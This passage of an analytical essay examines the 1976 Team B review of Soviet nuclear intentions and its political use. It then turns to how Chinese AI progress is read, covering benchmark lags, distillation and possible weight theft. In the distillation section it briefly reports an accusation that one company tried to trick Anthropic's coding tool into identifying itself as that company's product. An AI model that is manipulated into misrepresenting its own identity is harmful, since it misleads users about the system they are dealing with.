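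Team B and Soviet officers both saw signs of aggression in what the other side had built, but they relied on opposite evidence. Team B concluded from hardened Soviet facilities that Moscow meant to fight a nuclear war, while Soviet officers thought the poor protection of American silos showed that Washington meant to start one.

Garthoff's figures also make it less likely that the Soviets believed victory was approaching. The Soviet build-up, which Team B and others had called unprecedented, added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, while the United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 long-range nuclear warheads and bombs, and the Soviet Union had 6,000. The Soviets came closest to equality in 1990, when they had 10,700 and the United States had 12,700. Soviet leaders may still have wanted superiority, but their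 planners could count American warheads and would have known that they were behind.

Podvig's documents give more detail about why the Soviet Union built the missiles that alarmed Team B. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials and missile designers fought over nuclear strategy so bitterly that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". They disagreed over whether to keep the existing force of vulnerable missiles, which would have been of little use except in a first strike, or build missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. The leadership chose to build the new missiles, the multiple-warhead SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and put them in hardened silos. According to Podvig, it approved three different missiles largely to satisfy the competing design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos.

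The Soviets then spent heavily to make their forces more survivable. Nuclear tests in the late 1970s showed that the electronics in their missiles and warheads were the parts most vulnerable to radiation, so they redesigned the guidance systems with hardened components, even though these performed worse and were less reliable. They also kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated setbacks, and built radars and satellites to detect an American launch.

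Podvig takes this as strong evidence that Moscow was preparing to retaliate. Most of the evidence is weaker than he suggests, because a country that intends to fight a long nuclear war also needs missiles that can survive. The hardened electronics are slightly better evidence, since a planner who expected to fire first would have been reluctant to give up reliability for protection against an attack.

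The best evidence is a guided warhead that the Soviets were developing in the late 1970s but chose not to deploy. It was designed to steer itself towards its target, which would have made Soviet missiles much more accurate. Officials apparently considered deploying it between 1977 and 1979, but none of the missiles deployed in those years or the early 1980s carried it. Accuracy matters far more for destroying silos than for retaliating against cities. Team B had written that Moscow wanted the maximum attainable superiority, but Moscow seems to have passed up this advantage. However, the documents that Podvig cites do not establish how well the warhead worked, so the advantage may not have been attainable.

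Soviet planners also meant to reach their target of no more than 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stay at that level. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have about 10,000 by 1988, assuming that Moscow would ignore the SALT II limits.

### Who decided how many missiles to build

Team B inferred the Soviet leaders' aims from the size of their forces, which works only if the leaders chose that size. The BDM witnesses said that the arms industry had decided much of it. Factories delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for, and design bureaus competed to build different missiles for the same mission. When some officials proposed cutting production, defence industry managers objected that this would cause unemployment.

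The political leadership was in no condition to resist. Brezhnev's health had been failing for years, and he did very little after a major stroke in January 1976. That spring Dmitri Ustinov, who had spent his career running the arms industry, became defence minister. General Makhmut Gareev later said that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

If this account is correct, Team B was looking for a grand strategy in forces that industrial lobbying had done much to shape. But some of the main witnesses were General Staff officers, who had a strong motive to blame the industry for the arms race. Marshall, who had read Soviet evidence for decades, was not persuaded that the industrialists had determined the size of the forces.

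Podvig's documents support the witnesses, but they are not a fully independent check, because a large part of both accounts depends on Kataev. Podvig wrote that the interviews needed documentary evidence to be convincing, and he found most of his evidence in Kataev's papers. Kataev had also been one of the BDM witnesses, and had helped Hines arrange several other interviews and work out who had made decisions in Moscow. Still, notes and copies from the time are less vulnerable to hindsight than memories, and Podvig also drew on other interviews and on histories by the design bureaus.

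Podvig accepts that Moscow may have wanted military or political advantage, or at least parity, but thinks that industrial inertia mattered more than ideology in the Soviet programmes.

### Soviet doubts about mutual deterrence

In the 1970s American analysts argued mainly about whether Soviet leaders accepted mutual assured destruction or thought they could win a nuclear war. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued instead that Soviet leaders wanted a reliable ability to retaliate but doubted they could keep it as American weapons improved.

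Green developed the general theory in a later book, *The Revolution That Failed*, discussed in *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021). Green argued that two countries able to destroy each other still have reason to compete, which many scholars had denied. In Green's account, new technology can threaten either side's ability to retaliate, so each has to keep building to preserve it. Either may also hope to escape mutual vulnerability and gain an advantage. On this view, the arms race was rational even if its participants did not believe they could win a war.

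The reviewers admired the book but had reservations. Charles Glaser, whose own work Green was challenging, thought the nuclear balance was less delicate than Green claimed. Fiona Cunningham asked how far the theory applied outside the United States, since the book relies on American archives. Glaser's objection matters less for judging Soviet intentions, because Soviet leaders could have feared for their missiles even if the danger was small.

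The Soviets had some reason to be afraid. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) cites American estimates that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75% of its long-range warheads on ICBMs, mostly in silos at known locations. The United States had 24% of its warheads on ICBMs and 50% on submarines, which are much harder to find. If an attack destroyed 80% of the other side's ICBMs and nothing else, the Soviet Union would lose 60% of its warheads and the United States would lose 19%.

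Cameron argues that in the arms negotiations of the 1980s, Moscow tried to restrict accurate new American weapons and missile defences so that it could still inflict unacceptable damage after an American first strike. Soviet negotiators were therefore defending mutual vulnerability. They may have done so only because they were losing the technological competition, the same reason Team B gave for Soviet acceptance of the ABM Treaty. Even so, Moscow would not have spent a decade trying to secure its ability to retaliate if it had expected to win a nuclear war.

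Later evidence counts against both sides of the 1976 argument. Team B was right that Soviet leaders did not see mutual assured destruction as an adequate basis for their security, and estimators who expected them to be content with it were wrong. But Team B attributed this attitude to confidence, while Green and Long attribute it to fear. The difference matters for policy because more accurate American missiles might restrain a confident adversary but would lead a frightened one to build more weapons.

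### Risk-taking after 1976

Team B also predicted that the Soviet Union would become less cautious as it grew stronger. This prediction could be checked against later events, even without evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 is the best evidence that the panel was right. Until then the Soviet Union had seldom based combat units in the Third World, apart from brief deployments to Cuba in 1962 and Egypt in 1970–72. In the 1980 estimate, the DIA and the military services wrote that Soviet leaders were now confident that the balance had shifted in their favour, and predicted that Soviet foreign policy would become more aggressive as the advantage grew. CIA director Stansfield Turner replied that the historical record showed no certain link between the nuclear balance and Soviet behaviour.

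Afghanistan bordered the Soviet Union, and its communist government was losing a civil war. Turner's estimate of March 1980 suggested that the Soviets might feel freer to act only in places like this, where American interests were less central. They held back where the stakes were higher, as in Poland. They massed troops around it in late 1980 and again in late 1981, while an independent trade union was challenging communist rule, but did not invade.

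Team B's defenders could argue that American rearmament kept Moscow from exploiting its strength. Nobody can rule this out, but it does not explain Moscow's decision not to invade Poland in 1980, when Reagan had not yet taken office and the new American missiles were years away. The panel had suggested that the threat might be greatest between 1980 and 1983, so Soviet boldness should have been most visible then.

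In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unparalleled alert for signs of a surprise American nuclear strike, and Garthoff writes that its alarm peaked in late 1983. Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders themselves were. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* challenges the common view that a NATO exercise in November 1983 led them to consider pre-emptive war. If Miles is right, they were calmer than many accounts suggest, but that would not mean they were confident of victory.

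Ten years after Team B's report, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union and calling for radical disarmament. Garthoff concludes that the government needed "a more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'" in 1976. This is a little unfair, since hardly anyone in any government foresaw Gorbachev. But Team B had less excuse than most for overlooking Soviet weakness, because it had deliberately left the Soviets' chances of success out of its study.

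### The argument over vindication

Ten years after the review, Pipes still thought Team B had been right about the most important point. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (1986), he said that the Soviet Union strove for "global hegemony" by political and economic as well as military means. The BDM interviews do not refute this, because they dealt with nuclear forces. Soviet leaders could have hoped for a communist world and still believed that a nuclear war would destroy them.

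In the National Security Archive's 2009 announcement of the BDM interviews, William Burr said that Team B and others had exaggerated the Soviet danger, but that the official analysts had "also misunderstood Soviet nuclear thinking". In his view, the agencies had been too slow to see that Moscow wanted superiority, and American officials had been too relaxed about pre-emption.

The BDM interviews support the narrower defence that Pipes offered in 2003, that Soviet nuclear strategy differed from American strategy. But one of the main differences was the reverse of what the panel had led its readers to expect. From the 1970s American planners designed limited nuclear strikes, hoping to control a nuclear war once it had begun. Soviet officers considered limited responses too, but doubted that such a war could stay limited for long, and their doctrine called for massive retaliation against any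 use of nuclear weapons. Schlesinger, who had promoted the American plans as Secretary of Defense, told the BDM interviewers that he had counted on limited options to deter the Soviets because they were sure that even a small strike would lead to all-out war.

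## How a secret report entered the public argument over defence

In the winter of 1976–77, more than a decade before the Soviet testimony emerged, senators, journalists and the incoming Carter administration argued about Team B's conclusions. Hardly any of them had read the panel's report, which remained secret. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's choice for Secretary of State, conceded at his confirmation hearing that he had not read it.

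### The estimates of 1976 and 1977

The leaders of the two rival teams disagreed about how far the official estimate had moved. Pipes recalled that the draft estimate he received in late October 1976 was much like those of earlier years. The teams debated on 5 November, and on 2 December he listened with "mounting disbelief" as the agencies gave the Advisory Board an estimate that agreed with his panel on every essential point. He suspected that George Bush had ordered the changes, but admitted that he did not know.

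Howard Stoertz, who had been in charge of the estimate, replied in a letter to *Commentary*, the magazine that published Pipes's account. He wrote that the estimates had been growing gloomier for several years, mainly because Soviet programmes kept up their pace after the arms agreements of 1972. He said some of the changes in 1976 responded to valid points from the three panels, but the estimators had not simply adopted the outsiders' views, some of which he called "quite extreme". Bush had made much the same point in a covering memorandum to readers of the estimate, which is attached to Stoertz's *SSCI Statement on A/B Team Exercise* (1978). He wrote that the outsiders' views "did have some effect", but that the estimate was only the latest in a series of increasingly stark ones.

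Pipes had reason to claim victory and the other two had reason to deny it, so the estimates themselves are better evidence. In 1975 the agencies wrote that the Soviets would try for strategic dominance if they thought they could achieve it. In 1976 they wrote that the Soviets were already striving for forces that would leave them better off than the United States in a war. This was a real change, but the agencies did not agree in either year that Moscow thought it could win a nuclear war, the claim that most divided them from Team B.

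The dispute over missile accuracy gives a rough measure of the outsiders' influence. A New York Times story, kept as a clipping in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 1/3/1977 (2)* (1977), reported that the outsiders thought Soviet missiles might land within about 120 metres (a fifteenth of a nautical mile) of their targets. The agencies thought about 460 metres (a quarter of a nautical mile) more likely. Later official estimates put the figure at about 400 metres, so the agencies moved less than a fifth of the way towards the outsiders' figure.

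The outsiders had a clear opportunity to exert this influence. The CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977) records that both teams presented their views to the heads of the intelligence agencies before those officials considered the estimate. The drafters rewrote it three times, partly because of disagreements with the outsiders and partly because of dissents from General George Keegan, the Air Force intelligence chief.

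Keegan was also the source of the claim that the estimate had turned around "180 degrees". The newspaper reported it as his belief, and he had been contesting the estimates for 22 years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called the claim incorrect. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, complained in 1978 that the 1976 estimate still judged both sides' forces by the standards of mutual assured destruction, which strongly suggests that it had not adopted the panel's view.

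Some of the change came before Team B existed. Pulcini finds that the Advisory Board's complaints affected the 1975 estimate, in which the agencies wrote more about Soviet intentions and gave dissenting views more space. According to the State Department, when William Colby sent the estimate to President Ford, he described it as "more explicit than before" about the basis for its judgements and about their uncertainties.

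In January 1977, shortly before he left office, Bush issued another estimate, NIE 11-4-77, on overall Soviet strategic objectives. In his covering note, *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, he wrote that he wanted to help the reader understand the argument "rather than to resolve it". The agencies agreed that Soviet leaders had never accepted mutual assured destruction as a concept, but recognised mutual deterrence as a fact that would be very hard to change. They also agreed that Moscow wanted a military advantage and meant to avoid nuclear war.

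They disagreed about what Soviet leaders thought they could achieve. Some argued that those leaders believed the West was in irreversible decline, saw the ability to win a nuclear war as a practical goal, and expected to get closer to it within ten years. Others argued that Soviet leaders respected American industry and technology, and worried about their own economy and about China. In this view, the leaders would take advantages where they could, but did not expect a decisive shift by the mid-1980s.

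The first view was close to Team B's, which until then had appeared in the estimates mainly as a dissent but now had as much space as the opposing view. The panel probably helped bring this about, although the military intelligence services had held similar views for years and would have pressed for them anyway.

Setting the two arguments side by side made the dispute much easier to follow. But Bush chose not to identify which agencies held which view, and the estimate gave no odds for either. A president deciding whether to buy a new missile could not have learned from it which argument most of the experts believed.

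The Air Force intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the drafters wrote too often of Soviet "fear", "anxiety" and "worry", and warned readers not to let such words distract them from Moscow's determination to achieve superiority. What Soviet officers later told interviewers suggests that the words were accurate.

The review also had some effect on how the agencies worked. In his letter, Stoertz gave the panels part of the credit for later estimates paying more attention to Soviet military doctrine. He added that the agencies now consulted outsiders more often, but as advisers instead of competitors, and with a broader range of opinions. Carter abolished the Advisory Board in May 1977, and Reagan later revived it. Pulcini writes that Carter's administration considered the board prone to hawkish political pressure.

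### The leaks

The first leak came before Team B finished its work. On 20 October 1976 William Beecher of the Boston Globe described the exercise and named some of the panel's members. The presidential election was thirteen days away, but the rest of the press ignored the story. It also ignored a second article by Beecher on 17 December, in which unnamed sources called the report a devastating indictment of the CIA's estimators.

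On 26 December The New York Times reported on its front page that, according to a new CIA estimate, the Soviet Union was seeking superiority in arms. Its reporter David Binder quoted a senior military intelligence officer who called the estimate "very grim". Television networks and other newspapers took up the story at once.

Some of this information came from interviews that intelligence officials gave or encouraged, rather than from ordinary leaks. Bush spoke to Binder on the record about "worrisome signs", though he would not discuss the contents of the estimate. Pipes at first refused an interview, but agreed after Richard Lehman, a senior CIA official, said he had talked to Binder and encouraged Pipes to do the same. Another intelligence officer, in what the newspaper called an authorized interview, said that the debate between the teams had been "an absolute disaster for the C.I.A."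 Bush later told readers of the estimate that the selective leaks concerned him deeply. The Senate committee could not determine who had leaked the secret details.

The headline greatly helped Team B's case because it made the CIA itself appear to have concluded that Moscow wanted superiority. Few readers would have known how much the agencies still disagreed about what that meant. Readers could easily have dismissed a report by outsiders whom the organisers had chosen for their pessimism.

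On 1 January Carter answered that the United States was "still by far stronger" by most measures. Pipes complained, with some justification, that this was beside the point because his panel had studied Soviet aims, not which side was ahead. On 10 January Henry Kissinger told the National Press Club that the exercise was an attempt to "sabotage SALT II".

George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, called the estimate a "red herring" in The Harvard Crimson's *A New Academic Debate*. He compared it with earlier alarms, including the bomber and missile gaps and a late-1940s memorandum by Paul Nitze warning that the Soviets were set on world conquest. Pipes objected that Kistiakowsky had not seen the report, but people who cannot see the evidence for a warning may reasonably ask how similar warnings have turned out. Kistiakowsky's list was one-sided, however, because it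 left out the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s, which official forecasts had underestimated.

### The Committee on the Present Danger

Nitze and Pipes, both members of Team B, helped take its argument to the public through the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that campaigned for higher defence spending. Nitze was one of the group's founders, and Pipes joined its executive committee early in 1977. According to Pipes, the founders set up the Committee in the summer of 1976 but delayed announcing it until after the election so that neither campaign could exploit its findings. Its members included prominent Democrats such as Dean Rusk, Secretary of State under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson.

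The founders were organising the Committee at about the time Team B first met, in August, so it cannot have been a result of the panel's report. Pipes believed that the controversy over Team B helped the Committee by making the public more interested in Soviet forces. The Committee held press conferences, commissioned opinion polls and published figures on the military balance. Pipes wrote two of its policy statements, one on Soviet global strategy and the other on why Moscow wanted SALT II.

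The shared membership mattered because the report was secret. Pipes and Nitze could not publish the classified evidence, but their readers knew that they had seen it. Opponents outside the government could not check whether the evidence supported the two men's claims.

In July 1977 Pipes published an article in *Commentary* called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". Team B had worded this claim more tentatively in its secret report, writing that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded" that it could. Pipes later said the article explained how "politicized scientists" and uncritical supporters of arms control had misread the Soviet threat.

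The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977) reports that he told students at a dinner in October that the Soviets would surpass the Americans in almost all aspects of nuclear arms development by 1981 or 1982. The Soviets already had more missiles and greater throw weight, but in 1980 they still had far fewer long-range warheads and bombs than the Americans.

Podvig notes in *The window of vulnerability that wasn't* that many who saw Soviet modernisation as proof that Moscow sought a first-strike capability had ties to groups such as the Committee. Team B had made the same argument, which helped make the supposed vulnerability of American silos an issue in the 1980 election.

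By early 1978 officials in the Carter administration sounded more worried too. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan quoted Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, who had written that nobody could assume Soviet motives were those of "altruism or of pure deterrence". Moynihan took this as a sign that Team B's view had become respectable. Brown did accept that the build-up was serious, but he also said he was puzzled about why the Soviets were pushing so hard, so he had not adopted the panel's explanation.

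### SALT II and the trillion-dollar build-up

The title of Anne Cahn and John Prados's 1993 article, *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment*, links the panel to the enormous growth in American military spending in the 1980s. The panel's review came before that growth and could have contributed to it, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

| Date | Event | Connection with Team B |
|---|---|---|
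| May 1976 | CIA doubles its estimate of Soviet military spending | None; the panel had not yet met |
| June 1977 | Carter cancels the B-1 bomber | Runs against the panel's warnings |
| June 1979 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II | Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger campaign against it |
| Mid-December 1979 | Carter announces larger defence budgets | Possibly indirect, through the fight over SALT II |
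| Late December 1979 | Soviet troops invade Afghanistan | None, but many people saw it as confirming the panel's warnings |
| January 1980 | Carter asks the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II | Prompted by the invasion |
| July 1980 | Carter approves a new nuclear targeting policy, PD-59 | Disputed |
| January 1981 | Reagan takes office | Several members of the panel receive posts |

American spending had begun to recover before the panel could have affected it. NIE 11-4-77, which the agencies finished only weeks after Team B delivered its report, already discussed how Moscow saw the "recent turnaround in US defense spending". Defence budgets take much longer than a few weeks to change.

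The Pentagon was also using intelligence in the public argument over defence before the panel met. On 18 May 1976, the day the CIA released its doubled figure for Soviet military spending, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld told Ford that the revision made "no difference in their force strength", according to the State Department's record. He then said he would brief reporters "just to put the right spin on it".

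Ford signed a directive on 20 January 1977, his last day in office and seven weeks after Team B's report. State Department historians describe it as the first major overhaul of American defence policy since 1969. But Carter, his successor, had promised to cut the defence budget by $5 billion, and five months after taking office he cancelled the B-1, a bomber designed to get through Soviet air defences. There is no sign in these early decisions that the panel had much influence on the White House in 1977.

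Carter changed course gradually. In 1977 the NATO allies agreed to aim for 3% annual growth in military spending after inflation. In December 1979, about two weeks before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter announced plans to increase spending by about 5% the following year. The build-up therefore began before the invasion, though the invasion made further increases much easier to pass.

SALT II may explain part of it. The treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and several senators wanted more defence spending in return for their support. By making the treaty harder to pass, the Committee on the Present Danger probably increased the spending that Carter had to offer them. This is the most plausible way members of Team B could have affected spending before 1981, but the argument would have been much the same if they had never served on the panel.

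Supporters of the treaty also cited the Soviet build-up. Moynihan pointed out that Representative Les Aspin, in a paper that the State Department endorsed, had warned that without SALT the United States would be "entering a race in which we are already behind". Someone who believed that Soviet factories were outproducing American ones could just as easily favour arms limits as a faster American build-up.

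The invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of early ratification. In *After Afghanistan, What?*, published in Commentary, the strategist Edward Luttwak claimed that events had vindicated those who had warned about Soviet power, but regretted that "we failed to prevail" in time. He had a motive to blame Carter, but he evidently did not believe that his own side had directed American policy for the previous three years.

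Pipes thought Team B influenced the Carter administration more than this. He wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, commissioned studies that confirmed the panel's conclusions and led to PD-59, a directive that put more weight on striking Soviet military and political targets. Pipes called this the beginning of a radical shift. But James Schlesinger had promoted limited nuclear options as Secretary of Defense before Team B met, and American planners had aimed at military targets since the early 1960s. At most, the studies strengthened a policy that was already developing.

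The connection with the Reagan administration is much easier to document. A Newsday reporter wrote that with Reagan's election "Team B, in essence, became Team A." Reagan belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, and Pipes counted nearly thirty of its members among the officials Reagan chose in his first weeks. Pipes joined the staff of the National Security Council, Nitze became chief negotiator on medium-range missiles, and Paul Wolfowitz took over the State Department's planning staff.

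However, presidents tend to appoint people who already agree with them. Reagan had attacked détente in his campaign against Ford in the spring of 1976, before the panel existed. He would very probably have raised military spending without its report, particularly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the seizure of American hostages in Iran.

Pipes made the fairly modest claim that the panel had put into words doubts that were already spreading. He wrote that ideas travel so fast only when they have "already germinated in many minds". He named no weapons programme or vote in Congress that the report had decided. Even a small effect could have been expensive, since 1% of a trillion dollars is $10 billion. But Team B was one of many voices calling for more spending, and it is hard to see how anyone could isolate its effect.

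### The charge of politicization

Senator Gary Hart made the harshest official criticism of the exercise. In a February 1978 statement, he called it "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to force a bleaker estimate. He argued that the Advisory Board had found the estimates deficient only because its members disagreed with the conclusions. He also believed that the panel had intimidated analysts with more balanced views, and that the leaks were part of a longer campaign to justify new weapons.

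Hart was right about the choice of members and about how others used the leaks. He was less fair to the Board, which had raised specific technical objections in 1975. The panel also did not silence milder views. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the 1976 estimate because it thought the text too alarming, and NIE 11-4-77 gave the less alarming argument equal space.

Wallop was answering a narrower charge. He wrote that the committee's report led readers to ask who had gained from the leaks, and so to suspect Team B, and he called this "pure innuendo". Asking who gained is a reasonable way to begin an investigation, but it is not enough to establish who leaked. Critics of détente gained from the publicity, but CIA officials who resented the exercise also had reasons to talk, and some of them did.

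Pipes took the argument further by comparing Team B to a doctor who diagnoses a terminal illness. The patient's family might question the diagnosis, he wrote, but they would not accuse the doctor of ill will, and the doctor's motives have no bearing on whether the diagnosis is right. The point about motives is true, but a family can ask for the test results or see another doctor. Most Americans could not see Team B's evidence, so they had to judge how far to trust the people who had seen it, and the organisers' reasons for choosing those people mattered to that judgment.

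Pipes also thought the Senate's inquiry was biased. Harold Ford, who drafted its report, had recently retired from the CIA. According to Pipes, the first draft accused the panel and the Board of conniving at a political operation, and the committee removed these accusations only after he, Nitze and Daniel Graham objected. The committee confirmed that it had shown the report to some of the panel's members and then rechecked the record.

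The panel countered that the agencies had softened the estimates to protect détente. In 1986 Pipes described how this might have happened. He had heard from people who worked in intelligence at the time that the White House began to intervene in 1969–70. It told the analysts to stick to hardware and avoid what Kissinger called "talmudic" estimates, though it did not ask for particular conclusions. Pipes argued that, without open discussion of Soviet aims, the analysts slipped in their own comfortable assumptions about them.

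Other evidence supports part of this. Pulcini reports that in 1970 Kissinger often summoned the estimators to discuss the form and content of the military estimates. The Senate committee found that senior readers' preferences had narrowed the scope of the estimates.

But the pressure did not always favour détente. In the 1969 dispute over the SS-9, the Nixon administration wanted a more alarming estimate. That year William Rogers, the Secretary of State, asked for more on Soviet doctrine and strategy, and in 1971 Andrew Marshall, then on the National Security Council staff, called for deeper study of Soviet intentions. The administration seems to have wanted different things from the estimates depending on what it was then trying to get through Congress or agree with Moscow.

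According to Pulcini, Joshua Rovner concludes in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that the exercise had real benefits but that the politicization of the panel's membership eventually cancelled them out. Rovner's general theory is that leaders pressure intelligence agencies when they have publicly committed to a policy that powerful groups at home oppose. Pulcini's account of 1976 fits this theory fairly well. She writes that Ford gave in to the Board because hardliners in his own party were challenging him for the presidential nomination.

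The review could not win over voters because it was secret, and the first newspaper report of it appeared two months after Ford had secured the nomination. It could have appeased only the few influential people who knew about it, including the members of the Board.

The selection of Team B was politicized, if that term includes distorting the process that produces a judgement. There is much less evidence that anyone distorted the official estimate itself, since the agencies accepted some of the panel's points and rejected others. The evidence that the organisers were plotting against Carter is weaker still. The Board asked for a rival estimate in August 1975, fifteen months before his election, when the policy at risk was a Republican president's. Opponents of SALT II later used the results against Carter, but that does not show that they had planned the exercise for this purpose.

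### Later reviews

Congress set up a similar review in the 1990s, after the agencies estimated that no new country could hit the mainland United States with a long-range missile for fifteen years. The commission, which Rumsfeld led and on which Wolfowitz served, concluded in July 1998 that North Korea or Iran could do so within about five years of deciding to. Its members were unanimous, and because they included Richard Garwin, a physicist and critic of missile defence, their agreement counted for more than Team B's. But the forecast was hard to check because it started from a secret decision, and North Korea did not test an intercontinental missile until 2017. Critics have also compared Team B with a small Pentagon group under Douglas Feith that re-examined intelligence on Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. The group saw much closer ties between Iraq and al-Qaeda than the CIA did.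 The commission that investigated the attacks found no evidence of a working partnership between them, and in 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general judged that some activities of Feith's office had been inappropriate, though legal.

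## How China's AI progress is interpreted, and by whom

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had said that training its previous model, V3, cost only $5.6 million. Americans have argued ever since about how Chinese companies got so close and what China wants from AI. As in the dispute over Soviet forces, people who accept the same figures explain them in opposite ways, but many of them now have a financial interest in which explanation is accepted.

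### How far behind the Chinese models are

Analysts often measure the gap in months, by finding the older American model that a new Chinese one matches. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model some eight months older. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put another Chinese model level with an American one from six months earlier. Both lags are close to Epoch AI's average, so by this measure the gap has not narrowed much.

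Percentage differences in test scores give a more dramatic picture. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure of about 3% by October.

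The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro averaged 96% on three mathematics tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 98%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. When the best models are near full marks on a test, a weaker model can score almost as well while remaining much less capable. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

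DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CAISI is not neutral either. NIST, its parent agency, says CAISI's duties include helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of the lag is therefore more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, although outsiders cannot repeat the private test.

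### Four explanations

Chinese developers may simply be good at research and efficient with computing power. They may have obtained more advanced chips than the American government intended. They may also rely on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Or someone may have stolen an American model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run the model.

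| Explanation | What it implies about ability | What it implies about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and efficiency | Chinese companies could keep pace unaided, and perhaps overtake | Little, since every company wants better and cheaper products |
| Advanced chips | Progress depends on supplies that Washington can partly control | Little if the purchases are legal, more if the state organises smuggling |
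| Distillation | Real engineering skill, but dependence on stronger models | Willingness to break American companies' terms of use |
| Theft of weights | Ability to use a strong model, but not necessarily to build the next one | Hostile intent, if the state ordered it |

Each of these explanations could partly account for the same model. There is reasonable evidence of skill. After testing Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, CAISI wrote of "growing depth" in the Chinese industry because more and more companies were producing strong models. CAISI also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. Low prices are weaker evidence of skill, since a company can also sell at a loss.

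A theft that nobody noticed would make a rival look more capable than it was. Suppose a Chinese company's own research is 18 months behind the Americans. A year later it releases a stolen American model that is four months old. An observer unaware of the theft sees the lag fall from 18 months to four. The company seems to have made 26 months of progress in 12, more than twice the American pace, and on that trend it would take the lead within another four months. But it cannot take the lead by copying, and if the Americans protected their next model, it would probably fall further behind.

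An observer who believed the company was brilliant would also recommend the wrong remedy. The observer would urge American developers to build faster, which would give the thief better models to take, instead of urging them to improve their security first. The stolen model would still be dangerous, though, because it would work as well for the thief as for its makers.

Americans can also make the opposite mistake of attributing a rival's real skill to copying. They will then expect the rival to stall when they cut off its access, and it may not. Undetected theft is also too convenient an explanation, because a lack of evidence seems to fit it. Team B reasoned this way when it took the absence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines as a sign that one might be hidden.

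### The evidence on distillation

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and had hidden their identity behind intermediaries called "transfer stations". The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

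According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into identifying itself as a MiniMax product, which is hard to explain innocently.

But the agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large effort is evidence that a company values distillation, but it does not show how much worse the company's models would be without it. The number of tokens does not settle this either. A few billion tokens are a small share of the trillions that developers use to train a large model, but a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training.

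The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would have cost DeepSeek only $100,000. The larger omission is what American companies spent building the models that produced the data. If DeepSeek relied on that data, its low costs are weaker evidence of its efficiency than they seemed in January 2025.

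The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the Chinese models, but GPT-5 could not have been used to train the original R1, which started the alarm. A careful reader would want to know which of the other listed models could have been.

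The agencies wrote to warn companies and recommend defences, not to weigh the possible causes of China's AI progress. Like Team B, they answered a one-sided question, so their answer is weak evidence of how much skill or chips contributed to that progress.

For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Their warning is good evidence because they had used the method themselves.

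An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official was defending a government accusation, and the other two may have had ties to the companies. None of them offered a way to measure how much distillation contributed.

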